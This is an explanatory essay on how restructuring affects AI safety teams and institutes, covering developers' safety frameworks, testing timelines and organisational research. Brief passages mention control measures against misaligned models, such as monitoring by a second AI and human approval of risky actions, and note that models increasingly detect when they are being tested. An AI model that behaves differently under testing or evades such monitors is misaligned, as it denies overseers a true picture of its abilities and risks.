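# Does restructuring weaken or strengthen organisations that work on AI safety?

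## What restructuring is, and who does AI safety work

Restructuring is a deliberate change to who does what in an organisation and who reports to whom. It includes merging, splitting or closing teams, and changing an organisation's mandate or legal form. Organisations that work on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) restructure often, and the question is whether this makes them worse or better at finding and controlling dangers from AI. In 2026 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, put its safety and research teams under a single executive, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. The US government's institute for testing AI models changed its name and lost two directors in the same year, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

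OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are developers, meaning companies that train frontier AI models (the most capable of their time). The American body is a safety institute, meaning a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks, whatever its current name. Each of these organisations has a safety function, which is the people, procedures and powers it uses to find, report and control dangers from its AI systems or its tests. The definition includes powers because a tester who finds a danger also needs to be able to get someone to act on it. Safety performance is how well the safety function does its work, and it can fall even while a company makes a great deal of money.

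### The work of a safety function

Many developers describe this work in published policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, lists twelve such developers. The policies of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic differ in vocabulary and in who makes the final decision, but they set out the work in much the same order.

The work starts with deciding what to look for. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) names four dangers: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation of people; and loss of control, where humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It defines severe harm to include a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. Staff then write out scenarios and decide how capable a model must be for each scenario to become realistic. Google's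 *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls this threshold a Critical Capability Level, the minimum ability a model would need before it could cause severe harm.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, every covered model undergoes automated tests before release, each with a preset score that suggests the model may have crossed a capability threshold. If the results leave doubt, the company can order slower and more expensive work, such as attacks on the model by human experts or laboratory studies by outside evaluators. The testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, to find out what a determined attacker could get out of it. Even so, OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on the model's capabilities, since someone may later find a better way to prompt or equip it. Scores alone do not determine the final finding, which OpenAI calls a "holistic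 judgment", and Google acknowledges that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis. A test's usefulness therefore depends partly on the knowledge and judgment of the people who run it.

If the model has reached the threshold, or is close to it, engineers build safeguards. To guard against malicious users, they can train the model to refuse, monitor for suspicious use, or limit access to people the company has checked. To guard against a misaligned model, one that pursues goals its makers did not intend, they can have a second AI system monitor it, require human approval for risky actions, or keep it off the internet. OpenAI has two levels of threshold. At "High", safeguards must be in place before release, and at "Critical", they must also be in place during development. On 1 September 2026, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI rated a model "Critical" for the first time. It wrote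 that, with suitable tools and access, Astra could find previously unknown security holes in many well-defended systems and develop attacks on them without step-by-step human direction.

Next, somebody has to advise on release and somebody has to decide, and at OpenAI these roles are separate. A Safety Advisory Group reads the test results and the account of the safeguards, and may recommend release, more testing or stronger protection. The chief executive, or a delegate, decides. OpenAI says the group cannot "filibuster", meaning that leadership may decide without it. Leadership also appoints the group's members. A committee of the board can demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. These roles may change, because the company was rewriting the framework that defines them in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin,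 2026).

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), by contrast, subject experts draft a Risk Report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and how it should affect development and release. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that helps govern the company. The board and the trust must approve the report themselves only if a decision to go ahead rests largely on the argument that other developers' models already impose much of the risk. At Google DeepMind, a forum called Launch Review approves model releases (Google, 2026).

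Safety work continues after launch. Automated systems and human reviewers look for misuse, and Google also collects user feedback and monitors social media for signs of problems. Under OpenAI's incident response plan, staff first decide whether a problem is a safety incident and how serious it is. They then contain the damage, look for the root cause and work out whether the law requires a report to the authorities. Google writes that it uses lessons from monitoring and incidents to improve its tools, training and procedures.

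Safety work used to centre on a model's release, but more of it now happens earlier. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, dated 18 August 2026, pointed to two warnings: a security incident that involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical grade. Six weeks later, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). By November, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI was sorting its safeguards by stage, with sealed-off test environments during research, close monitoring when its own staff use a model, and protection against misuse once the public does. When safety staff step in this early, they judge researchers' work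 while it is still under way.

### Developers and institutes

An institute does some of these tasks, such as testing models and studying safeguards, but it has no product to withdraw or customers to monitor. Britain's AI Security Institute is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, with over 100 technical staff and priority access to leading models. It tracks AI development, evaluates risks to national security and public safety, and works on ways to reduce them.

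The American institute belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is part of the Commerce Department. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the staff make voluntary agreements with developers and test models for abilities that bear on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. They also examine foreign systems for hidden backdoors and represent the United States abroad in opposing regulation that NIST considers burdensome. ABC News puts the budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's.

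In most countries an institute has no power over whether a model is released. In the United States, an executive order asks developers to submit new models for voluntary review (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The White House finished a framework for these tests, also voluntary, in August 2026. It did not release the text to the public, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. An institute's findings therefore have an effect only if a developer fixes the model, a minister acts, or readers put pressure on either of them.

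The state may still hold the power elsewhere. *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes an export-control directive that the US Commerce Department issued in June 2026, which in effect forced Anthropic to take its Mythos and Fable models off the market. The department lifted the ban before the end of the month, after the commerce secretary said he was satisfied with Anthropic's safety plans. The report adds that the institute was not at the centre of the affair, although it is part of the same department.

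Developers and institutes also differ in whom they have to be independent of. Independence here means being able to reach and report a finding without the consent of the people whose work is being judged. Inside a developer, safety staff need independence from their own colleagues, both the researchers who trained the model and the managers who want to sell it. An institute judges the work of outsiders, but under a voluntary system it can see an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. It also has political superiors, who set its budget and mandate.

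### Five kinds of change

News reports use "reorganisation" or "shake-up" for at least five different things.

In one kind of restructuring, managers change the organisation chart by merging, splitting or closing teams. This changes who testers report to and whose priorities determine their work. OpenAI's merger of safety and research is an example.

Restructuring can also move authority, such as the right to delay a release, order more tests or see the results, without moving any staff. In April 2026 Anthropic used a few sentences in a policy document to give its trust the power to request outside review of Risk Reports and to approve the company's choice of reviewers. OpenAI made a larger change of this kind in May 2024, when it announced a board committee that, according to OpenAI (2025), "has the authority to delay a release until safety concerns are resolved".

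A change of mandate alters what an organisation is supposed to look for. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers its framework tracks and left it to other policies. Thirteen months later, in a document written to meet Californian and European law, OpenAI listed harmful manipulation among its four main dangers, though it called its approach exploratory. The same staff could have done the testing throughout. NIST (2025) announced the first renaming of the American institute, which removed "safety" from its title but kept it inside NIST. Changes of legal form belong with changes of mandate because they determine which entity has which duties. At OpenAI, one company is responsible for complying with the Californian law, and an Irish subsidiary with its own board is responsible for complying with the European code.

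Rapid growth changes an organisation even if its organisation chart stays the same. If a team grows from 20 to 60 people in a year and nobody leaves, two-thirds of its members are new by the end of that year. The British institute describes itself as "scaling quickly".

Leaders or specialists can leave without changing the organisation chart, whether or not they are replaced. Some turnover is deliberate. Members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group serve one-year terms and its chair rotates. Leadership may reappoint members to preserve knowledge and experience, an option it doesn't have when someone resigns.

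Growth and turnover are not restructuring in the strict sense, because they don't change how work is divided or who reports to whom, but they tend to happen at the same time. OpenAI's head of safety systems left as the company merged its teams, and the American institute was renamed and went through two directors within months. When an organisation's safety performance then improves or declines, it is hard to tell which change was responsible.

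A team's place on the organisation chart is especially easy to confuse with its authority. Suppose a developer called Larch has a Model Risk team of twelve, whose head can hold any release for two weeks. The company then ends the right to hold releases and requires the team to send its findings to the vice-president for products, who decides whether they go any further. The team keeps its name, its staff and its page on the website. Three days before a model is due out, the testers discover that it will write working attack code for a beginner. They can report this, but they can no longer delay the release.

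Suppose Larch had closed the team instead. It moves the twelve people into three research groups, has them run the same tests, and adds a written rule that any one of them can hold a release for two weeks. Newspapers report that Larch has abolished its safety team. When the same finding turns up on Tuesday, one of the twelve invokes the rule, and Larch doesn't release the model on Friday.

In August 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had in July disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from the company's models. OpenAI disputed the report and said the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). "Team" can mean a name on an organisation chart, a group of colleagues or a set of tasks, so to settle the disagreement, outsiders would need to know who now runs the tests and whose objection can delay a launch.

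## How to tell a fragile organisation from an adaptive one

Outsiders who know who runs the tests after a restructuring still have to find out whether the testing is as good as before. The answer depends partly on when they look. A team that loses its manager and half its routines in March may do poor testing all summer and its best testing yet by the following spring, so a critic and a defender of the change can both quote true figures.

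### Fragile, robust, resilient and adaptive

An organisation is fragile if its safety performance falls sharply under change and recovers slowly or not at all. It is robust if its performance barely falls, at least under the kinds of change it has prepared for. Preparing for one kind of shock can leave it exposed to another. *Resilience is a Verb* (Woods, 2018) draws on work by Carlson and Doyle, who found that complex systems can withstand the disturbances they were designed for and still be fragile to surprises and design flaws. For example, a developer that trains a deputy for every senior tester is robust to resignations. But if the chief executive moves the whole department under the head of products, the deputies can't restore its reporting line to the board.

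"Resilience" originally meant timber's ability to take a sudden load without breaking. Erik Hollnagel, in *Resilience Engineering*, traces how the meaning changed in the field of that name, which studies how organisations keep working through disturbances. The field's first book, in 2006, defined resilience as the ability to keep or regain a stable state after a major mishap or under continuous stress. By 2010 the definition no longer mentioned a stable state. It described a resilient system as one that adjusts its work before, during or after a disturbance so that it can keep doing what its job requires. A safety team that returns to exactly its old tests after a crisis is resilient by the 2006 definition, but not by the later one if the AI models have changed in the meantime.

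An organisation is adaptive if, after a change, it handles new dangers better than its old structure would have. This means comparing its safety performance with what the old teams would achieve against today's models, not with what they achieved last year. An adaptive organisation doesn't have to change constantly. Woods describes adaptive capacity as a potential that exists before anything goes wrong, and it includes the ability to recognise that the present plan is still good enough.

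Hollnagel breaks an organisation's potential to adapt into abilities that an outsider can look for. A safety team that can only monitor and respond runs the tests it has and reacts to alarms. If it can also learn, it rewrites its tests after a surprise. If it can anticipate, it starts building tests for a capability before any model has it, and accepts that the work may be wasted. Hollnagel ranks organisations highest when they also anticipate the effects of their own changes. For example, before merging two teams, a developer might ask which tests will lapse during the move.

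In *Antifragile*, the essayist Nassim Taleb calls a thing resilient if it resists shocks and stays the same, whereas Hollnagel calls a system resilient if it adjusts. Taleb calls a thing antifragile if the shock itself improves it. An adaptive organisation need not be antifragile, since the shock may only harm it and the benefit may come entirely from how its managers respond.

Taleb's account of fragility is still useful. *Mathematical Definition, Mapping, and Detection of (Anti)Fragility* (2012), which he wrote with Raphael Douady, links fragility to the curvature of the response, meaning that harm grows faster than the shock that causes it. A team of twelve that loses two testers may finish one test a week late. If it loses four, it may have nobody left who can run the biology tests. Taleb also pointed out, in Edge's *What Scientific Concept Would Improve Everybody's Cognitive Toolkit?*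 (2011), that a thing can be fragile to some events and not to others. Calling a safety institute fragile is therefore not very informative without specifying the threat, such as a budget cut, a new director or a rush of new staff.

### When a restructuring pays for itself

The same organisation can be fragile in the short run and adaptive in the long run. Suppose, using invented figures, that its safety performance stands at 100 before a restructuring. On the day of the change, performance falls to 80 because testers have new managers and half-finished handovers. It then rises at a steady rate to 110 over twelve months.

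Performance rises by 2.5 points a month, so it passes 100 at month 8. The transition loss is the total shortfall up to that point. On a graph, it is a triangle eight months long and 20 points deep, with an area of 80 point-months (a point-month is one point for one month). The organisation recovers 20 point-months between months 8 and 12. After that, it performs 10 points above its old level, so it recovers the remaining 60 in another six months, and by month 18 the gains have offset the loss.

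Two inspectors can judge the same organisation differently without either being mistaken, because they visit at different times. Performance is 87.5 in month 3, which gives the first inspector good reason to call the organisation fragile, but it is 110 when the second visits in month 20.

More generally, if performance drops by *d* points and then climbs over *T* months to *g* points above its old level, the break-even month is *T*(*d* + *g*)/2*g*, provided the drop is at least as large as the gain. Halving the drop to 10 brings break-even forward to month 12. Halving the final gain to 5 pushes it back to month 30. If managers replace the new arrangement before it breaks even, its gains never make up for the initial loss. A company that restructured every twelve months, falling to 80 each time, would finish every year at 110 but average only 95.

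All this assumes that the old arrangement would have stayed at 100, which is doubtful in AI because tests become less informative as models improve. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that many frontier models now score so highly on routine cybersecurity tests that developers and outside evaluators struggle to measure what the models can do. If the old arrangement loses one point a month while the new one keeps pace with the technology and loses nothing, the new arrangement overtakes the old at month 5.7 and makes up the accumulated loss by about month 11.4.

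| Month | Performance after restructuring | Running balance if the old arrangement had stayed at 100 | Running balance if it had lost 1 point a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 90 | −60 | −52 |
| 8 | 100 | −80 | −48 |
| 12 | 110 | −60 | +12 |
| 18 | 110 | 0 | +162 |

The wait for break-even is shorter only if the new structure ages more slowly than the old one. If both lose a point a month, the gap between them is the same as in the first version, and break-even goes back to month 18. A manager who argues for restructuring because "our structure is out of date" therefore also needs a reason to think that the new structure will age more slowly.

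### Why averages mislead

Counting in point-months lets a surplus in December offset a shortfall in April. That is fair for a backlog of paperwork, but not for a grave accident, such as a released model helping someone carry out an attack that kills people, because better testing in December doesn't undo it. Taleb's Edge essay illustrates the problem with averages by pointing out that an hour at 0°F and an hour at 140°F average out at 70°F.

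To include this in the model, suppose the chance of a grave accident is 1% a month when performance is 100, and that it doubles with every ten points lost and halves with every ten gained. This is what Taleb calls accelerating harm. On the day of the restructuring, the monthly risk jumps to 4%. Over the first year, the chance of at least one grave accident is about 18%, against 11% if managers had changed nothing. Afterwards the monthly risk is only 0.5%, but the cumulative risk stays above that of an unchanged organisation until about month 28, ten months later than the point-month count suggested. Even then, only the odds are equal, and lower risk later does not undo the harm for a developer that has an accident in month 2.

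An early drop in performance may still be worth accepting if models become more dangerous every year, because good performance later would then protect people from worse harms than good performance now. Managers can also choose when to restructure. A drop between two releases, with no large training run under way, exposes people to much less risk than one in the week before a launch.

Woods gives another reason to distrust averages. He writes that as systems grow larger and more interconnected, their average performance improves, but the proportion of large collapses also rises. For example, a developer that merges its test teams into one pipeline might improve its average performance, but a single wrong assumption in the pipeline could then spoil every test.

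### Measuring safety performance

Nobody can measure safety performance directly, so observers use substitutes. The most obvious is incidents, which are the harm that a safety function exists to prevent. Some of them come to light whether or not the company wants them to. But grave incidents are rare, so a record without any is weak evidence of safety. An organisation with a 1% risk of a grave accident each month has a 79% chance of getting through two years without one, and an organisation with a 4% risk still has a 38% chance. Near misses are more common and so more informative, at least in principle. The European Union's 2025 *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI) defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. But outsiders seldom hear of near misses unless the organisation tells them.

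Testing time is easier to measure. In TechBriefly (2025), eight people who worked for OpenAI or tested its models from outside said they had just days to evaluate new models. They had six months for GPT-4, and some of its worrying abilities came to light only after two months. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) explain in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators with more time can design tests for the particular model, fix their own errors and run the tests again, so they are less likely to miss a dangerous ability. Under the European code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods.

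Few of the published figures come near that. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a blogger who writes as miclchen used an AI model to collect them, then made spot checks. METR had seven days with a version of GPT-4.5 in early 2025 and three weeks with GPT-5 that summer. In February 2026, the British institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo Research, a non-profit that looks for deceptive behaviour in models, gave no formal assessment of that model because the experiments it wanted would have taken too long to develop. In April, the biosecurity group SecureBio had eight days with GPT-5.5. These periods are all short, but they don't shrink steadily over time, and they cover only cases where someone disclosed the length of access.

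Testers can't always use every day of access for testing, as miclchen warns. According to Axios, researchers often share one connection to the model with other testers and soon reach its usage limit. Testers may also learn more from a week of inspecting the model's internal workings than from a month of typing questions. Models increasingly detect when they are being tested, and more days of access don't solve that. A long testing period for one organisation also doesn't make up for leaving out another. Anthropic reportedly left the British institute out of pre-release testing of Mythos 5.1, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argues that the period before release is no longer the important one, since a capable misaligned model can do harm during training or internal tests.

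*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, asks developers to state how long their safety teams had to consider the results before the model's release. This measure is less familiar than the number of testing days, but it bears more directly on restructuring. A reorganised team might run every test on schedule and then have only one afternoon to debate what the scores mean, and the number of testing days would not reveal that problem.

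Another measure is what an organisation's published safety reports contain and when they appear. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) examined developers' reports on their own models and found that 1,302 evaluation results, or 87%, came out with the model and 191 came out later. The later results tended to be more complete but were less useful, because people had already chosen and adopted the models. Fairness results for GPT-3.5, for example, appeared a year and a half after its release. Since completeness and timeliness can conflict, an observer has to record both.

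Still, a report shows only what an organisation publishes, and its work may be better or worse than that. In June 2026, administration officials reportedly told the American institute to stop publishing its evaluations of AI models, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. Anyone who judged the institute by its publications would conclude that it had collapsed, even if its staff were testing models as well as ever.

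A company's record of keeping its commitments helps show whether its safety function still has influence when those commitments become expensive. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or withdrawn pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger thresholds. Reviewers called this "moving goalposts", and it is a bad sign. But counting broken promises favours companies that promised little, and an adaptive organisation has to be free to drop a rule that no longer fits. Observers therefore need to know when and why a commitment changed. A company that rewrites a threshold a year before any model approaches it has probably learned something, whereas one that does so in the week a model crosses it is more likely to be clearing the way for a launch.

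The same index is also the best-known outside rating. For the July 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C. OpenAI was down from a C+ in the previous edition, and xAI fell from fourth place to seventh. Because the index gathers scattered evidence and comes out about twice a year, readers may be tempted to use it to compare organisations before and after a restructuring.

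The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is an imprecise way to tell a fragile organisation from an adaptive one. Between the two editions, the organisers added one reviewer and two indicators, on major incidents and military use. Reviewers choose their own weights within each area. They rely mostly on public information, and the institute has to assume that official reports are truthful. Only five of the nine companies answered its survey, and xAI, which had answered before, did not. The overall grade is an average across areas, so openness about a model's instructions can offset a poor plan for keeping control of the model. Evidence collection ended on 3 June 2026, so the grades cannot reflect anything OpenAI did to its preparedness team in July.

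None of these measures captures informal checks, such as a colleague noticing a strange result and walking over to ask about it. Woods argues that people constantly catch problems the official plan doesn't cover, but that distant managers rarely notice because skilled work looks easy. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that its focus on documented practices may undervalue safety culture. A restructuring can break up these habits long before any of the measures change.

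### Separating the effect of restructuring from everything else

Even with a perfect measure of performance, it would be hard to tell whether restructuring caused any difference. Troubled organisations reorganise more often than healthy ones, so a simple comparison will find that restructured organisations perform worse, even if restructuring does no harm. Restructuring can also look more helpful than it is, because managers often act after an unusually bad spell, and such spells tend to end by themselves. If an institute changes directors after its worst quarter, the next quarter will probably be better anyway, and people will credit the new director for the improvement.

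Better detection creates a different problem, because recorded incidents can rise while the danger falls. Suppose ten dangerous events occur at a developer in a year and its staff notice three. After a restructuring, only eight occur, but the staff notice six. New reporting rules also raise the recorded number. The European code sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, such as two days where critical infrastructure is affected, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) notes that in October 2026 the Super Intelligence Force, an American government body, gave Emil Michael the task of setting up ways to report incidents. Recorded incidents were already rising before that, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. A further rise in 2027 would therefore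 be hard to attribute to any organisation's restructuring.

Some measures of danger count the restructuring itself. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs an automated monitor of AI incidents and hazards. Its entry *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* classes the reported closure of the preparedness team as a hazard because less oversight could plausibly lead to harm, though it notes no actual harm. That may be a sensible warning. But a researcher who used the monitor's hazard count to test whether closing safety teams leads to danger would find a link partly because the count includes the closures.

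Several changes also often happen at once. In the same year, the American institute was renamed and changed directors more than once, an executive order divided the testing of models among several national security agencies, and, days after that order, the institute was reportedly ordered to stop publishing. Comparing its work in 2025 and 2026 could not show how much of the difference each change caused.

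A more informative comparison would begin before the restructuring. Larch, the invented developer, plans to move its testers into research groups. Some months before the move, it pays an outside group to hide 20 dangerous behaviours in test copies of a model. The outsiders record how many the testers find, how long they take, and how long it is before someone with authority acts. They repeat the exercise at least once before the move, to see whether performance was already rising or falling, and then every few months for two years or longer. Each time, they hide new behaviours in current models. Because the outsiders know how many behaviours they hid, they won't mistake better detection for an increase in danger.

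To estimate how Larch would have done without restructuring, the same tests should also be given to a developer that has similar models and the same laws but did not restructure. Say Larch's testers find 14 of the 20 faults before the restructuring and 12 eighteen months after it. At the other developer, the number falls from 14 to 8 over the same period, because faults are harder to find in newer models. If Larch would otherwise have followed the same path, the restructuring helped its testers find four more faults. With only 20 faults, that difference could be luck, so the exercise would need more faults or more companies.

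A large developer could make this comparison without a rival's help by moving its cybersecurity testers to the new structure first and its biology testers six months later, so that each group serves for a while as a comparison for the other. It should report separate results for the people who stayed throughout, since otherwise the effect of a few resignations could be mistaken for an effect of the new structure. It should also publish the most serious fault the testers missed alongside the total they found, because a score of twelve out of twenty is the same whether the eight missed faults were trivial or one of them was a working recipe for a bioweapon.

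## Why reorganisation can weaken an organisation

After two teams merge, testers may do worse work even with the same skills and software, because they don't yet know whom to ask about an odd result, who signs off a report, or which of their new colleagues tend to miss things. Sociologists have studied this kind of disruption since the 1960s in newspapers, start-ups, car makers and public agencies, so applying their results to AI developers and safety institutes means extrapolating from other fields.

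### Structural inertia

Much of this research goes back to a 1984 argument by Michael Hannan and John Freeman. They began with the people an organisation depends on, such as customers, investors and regulators. These people favour organisations whose work varies little in quality (reliability) and whose staff can show how they spent money and reached decisions (accountability). Organisations that lack these qualities lose support and tend to close.

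Reliable work needs a structure in which people's roles, powers and working habits stay much the same from day to day. Kelly and Amburgey (1991), who applied this argument to American airlines, say the structure is stable because staff come to take the organisation's goals and arrangements for granted and turn repeated tasks into standard routines.

The things that keep an organisation's structure stable also make it hard to change deliberately. Hannan and Freeman called this structural inertia, the tendency of organisations to change their core features more slowly than their surroundings change. They saw it as a by-product of doing a job reliably, not necessarily a sign of lazy management.

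If managers change an organisation's core, they break the routines that made its work reliable. Staff have to learn new roles and rebuild working relations, and reorganising takes time away from their work. For a while the organisation resembles a new one, and new organisations fail more often than old ones. Arthur Stinchcombe named this higher failure rate the "liability of newness" in 1965. He pointed out that people in a new organisation work with strangers and have no settled routines for dividing the work or rewarding those who do it well.

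*"The liability of newness" revisited* (Yang and Aldrich, 2017) tested Stinchcombe's idea on American businesses from the moment their founders began work. Earlier researchers had mostly relied on registers of established firms, which leave out ventures that collapse before they are registered. With those ventures included, early failure was much more common than previous research had suggested. Founders' later actions, such as raising more money and setting up routines, affected survival more than what they had started with. If the same is true of a restructured safety team, its managers' work in the following months matters more than the initial plan they announced.

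Some researchers found a different pattern, which they called the liability of adolescence. Few firms failed in their first months, while their initial resources lasted, and the failures came later. A restructured safety team could also seem to do well at first, by running the tests its predecessors built, until a new model made those tests useless. An inspector who came six weeks after the restructuring might therefore find nothing wrong.

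### What counts as the core

*Organizational identities and the hazard of change* (Hannan, Baron and colleagues, 2006) lists the four features that Hannan and Freeman counted as core: an organisation's mission, its form of authority, its main technology (including the skills of its staff) and its way of dealing with outsiders. In a university, lecturers change textbooks all the time, but replacing a liberal arts curriculum with vocational training would be extraordinarily difficult. Giving a safety team new software to run the same tests is like changing a textbook, whereas taking away the testers' right to hold a release changes the form of authority.

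The line between core and peripheral changes isn't always clear. Dobrev, Kim and Carroll, in *Shifting Gears, Shifting Niches* (2003), point out that one group of researchers classed replacing a chief executive as peripheral, while another study treated replacing a newspaper's editor-in-chief as core. If researchers can classify a change after seeing its results, no result can count against the theory. Dobrev and colleagues prefer to judge a change by how many further, unplanned changes it forces on the rest of the organisation.

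Suppose Larch, the invented developer, moves its biology testers into a research group. They lose access to the secure server where they kept their dangerous prompts, so someone has to arrange a new one. They also have to learn the research group's procedure for hiring outside experts. The cybersecurity testers, who used to borrow the biologists' scripts, now have to write their own. If each change forces *r* others on average, and *r* is less than 1, a single decision leads to 1/(1 − *r*) changes in total, which is two if *r* is 0.5 and ten if it is 0.9. A manager who counts only the change on the organisation chart will badly underestimate the disruption in a closely connected department.

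The premise that outsiders reward reliability is hard to apply to AI safety. Customers notice when a chatbot is down for a day, but they can't see whether anyone tested it properly for knowledge of bioweapons. A developer with unreliable safety testing may therefore lose no support until there is an accident. The argument that reorganisation can break routines still applies, because it doesn't depend on outsiders rewarding reliability.

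### The harm of moving and the harm of arriving

A restructuring may do harm because the new arrangement is worse than the old one, for example because testers now answer to the head of products. It may also do harm because switching is disruptive, even if the new arrangement is better. Researchers call the effect of the new arrangement a content effect and the effect of switching to it a process effect. In the earlier break-even example, the 20-point drop was a process effect and the eventual 10-point gain was a content effect.

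Managers can reduce a process effect by moving people gradually or between launches, but even a careful handover will not fix a reporting line that lets the head of products suppress a finding.

To tell the two apart, a researcher needs some organisations that changed structure and some that never did. Suppose some safety institutes have always grouped their testers by type of danger, others have always done so by AI model, and a few have switched from danger to model. Comparing the institutes that never switched shows which arrangement works better. Comparing those that switched with those that always grouped by model gives an estimate of how much switching itself weakens an institute, provided the switchers weren't unusual in some other way.

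Most studies of this kind measure the hazard of failure, which is the chance that an organisation that has survived so far will fail in the next short period. They treat each influence on the hazard as a multiplier. For example, suppose moving to a new structure triples the hazard at first, an effect that fades over time, while the structure itself halves the hazard permanently. Just after the move, the hazard is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 times its old level, and once the disruption has passed, it is half its old level.

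### Newspapers

In *Resetting the Clock*, Amburgey, Kelly and Barnett (1993) followed 1,011 Finnish newspaper organisations over 193 years and studied changes such as how often a paper came out. A change immediately raised the risk of failure, and the extra risk then declined, as would be expected if change makes an organisation temporarily new again. The effect depended on the type of change and on when in a newspaper's life it happened.

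A newspaper that had just changed was also more likely to make another change of the same type, and this tendency faded over time too. Managers who have reorganised once know how to do it again, which may lead them to start another reorganisation before the disruption from the last one is over.

How much this matters depends on how fast the disruption fades. Suppose, as an invented example, that each change doubles the hazard, and that its effect, measured on a logarithmic scale, halves every year and adds to what remains of earlier effects. An organisation that changes every three years eventually has about 2.2 times the normal hazard just after each change and 1.1 times just before the next. One that changes every year eventually has four times the normal hazard just after each change and twice just before the next.

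### Start-ups in Silicon Valley

Hannan, Baron and colleagues studied young technology companies in the 1990s, the companies most like AI developers in any of these studies. The companies were no more than ten years old when the study began and had at least ten employees. Researchers asked each founder what organisational model they had in mind when starting the company, and asked the current chief executive what model they had in mind now.

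The researchers sorted the answers by why employees would stay (interesting work, a sense of belonging or money), how the company chose them (skills, potential or fit) and how it controlled their work (peers, professional norms, formal procedures or direct oversight). For example, if a founder had planned to hire people who would love the company and supervise one another, but a later chief executive hired for skills and relied on formal procedures, the researchers recorded a change of employment model. About half the companies had changed models.

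The researchers then tracked the companies until June 2001. Of the 154 they could include in the failure analysis, 28 failed, meaning that they disbanded, vanished or sold themselves in what observers described as unsuccessful circumstances. Changing the employment model roughly tripled the hazard of failure, multiplying it by about 3.3 without an outside chief executive and 3.1 with one. Bringing in an outside chief executive without changing the model had no appreciable effect.

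Hannan and colleagues conclude that changing a company's employment model, meaning what employees understand as the basis of their relationship with the company, is more dangerous than changing its leader. The estimates are rough because they rest on 28 failures. The study is still decent evidence that changing the model is risky, since the published figures imply a 95% range of about 1.2 to 9 times the normal failure rate for companies that changed only the model. It is weak evidence that a new chief executive is harmless, because only 18 companies had an outside chief executive and an unchanged model, and the range for them runs from about one-sixth of the normal failure rate to nearly five times.

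Share prices showed a similar pattern for the 42 companies that went public during the study. Those that had changed their model and had no outside chief executive grew about 5% more slowly each month than comparable companies. Over three years, a company that had kept its model would end up worth 5.8 times as much as one that had not. However, changing the model made no clear difference to whether a company went public.

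Here too, a hidden problem could have caused both the changes and the failures. The researchers measured the changes first, so the failures can't have caused them. The only things they found that predicted a change of model were industry, revenue and age, which the analysis already took into account. They also reasoned that investors would have spotted a hidden weakness and marked the company down on its first day of trading, which didn't happen. They admit that this doesn't settle the question. They also looked for particular changes of model that helped companies. The only robust benefit they found was that companies that gave up a model built on recruiting stars seemed to go public sooner.

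AI developers also depend on expert staff who can easily find work elsewhere. If a developer recruits researchers by promising that a bad test result can stop a launch, withdrawing that promise later is closer to changing the employment model than adding a unit to the organisation chart would be. The Silicon Valley results would then suggest that people will leave or stop trying. In earlier research on some of the same companies, changing the model was associated with higher staff turnover, even after accounting for downsizing and financial or legal turmoil.

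The results on bankruptcy measure whether organisations survive, which is different from how well they do safety work. The results on turnover apply better to AI safety organisations, because testing depends on the judgment of the people who do it, but they don't show that the testing got worse.

### American car makers

Dobrev and colleagues used records of every known American car maker from 1885 to 1981. They counted a company as changing when the midpoint of its range of engine power shifted, as when a maker of large cars added a small one. This is a change in products and technology, but it usually disturbs the organisation too. In 1938, for example, Ford tried to reach new customers with a smaller car. After several years of development, the car weighed 600 pounds less than the regular Ford but cost only $36 less to build, and Ford gave it up.

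Averaged over all companies, a shift did not clearly raise the hazard of closing or leaving the industry. The effect depended on size. From the published coefficients, with *s* as the number of cars a company made in a year, a shift multiplied the hazard by roughly

exp(−0.33 + 0.22 ln *s* − 0.014 (ln *s*)²)

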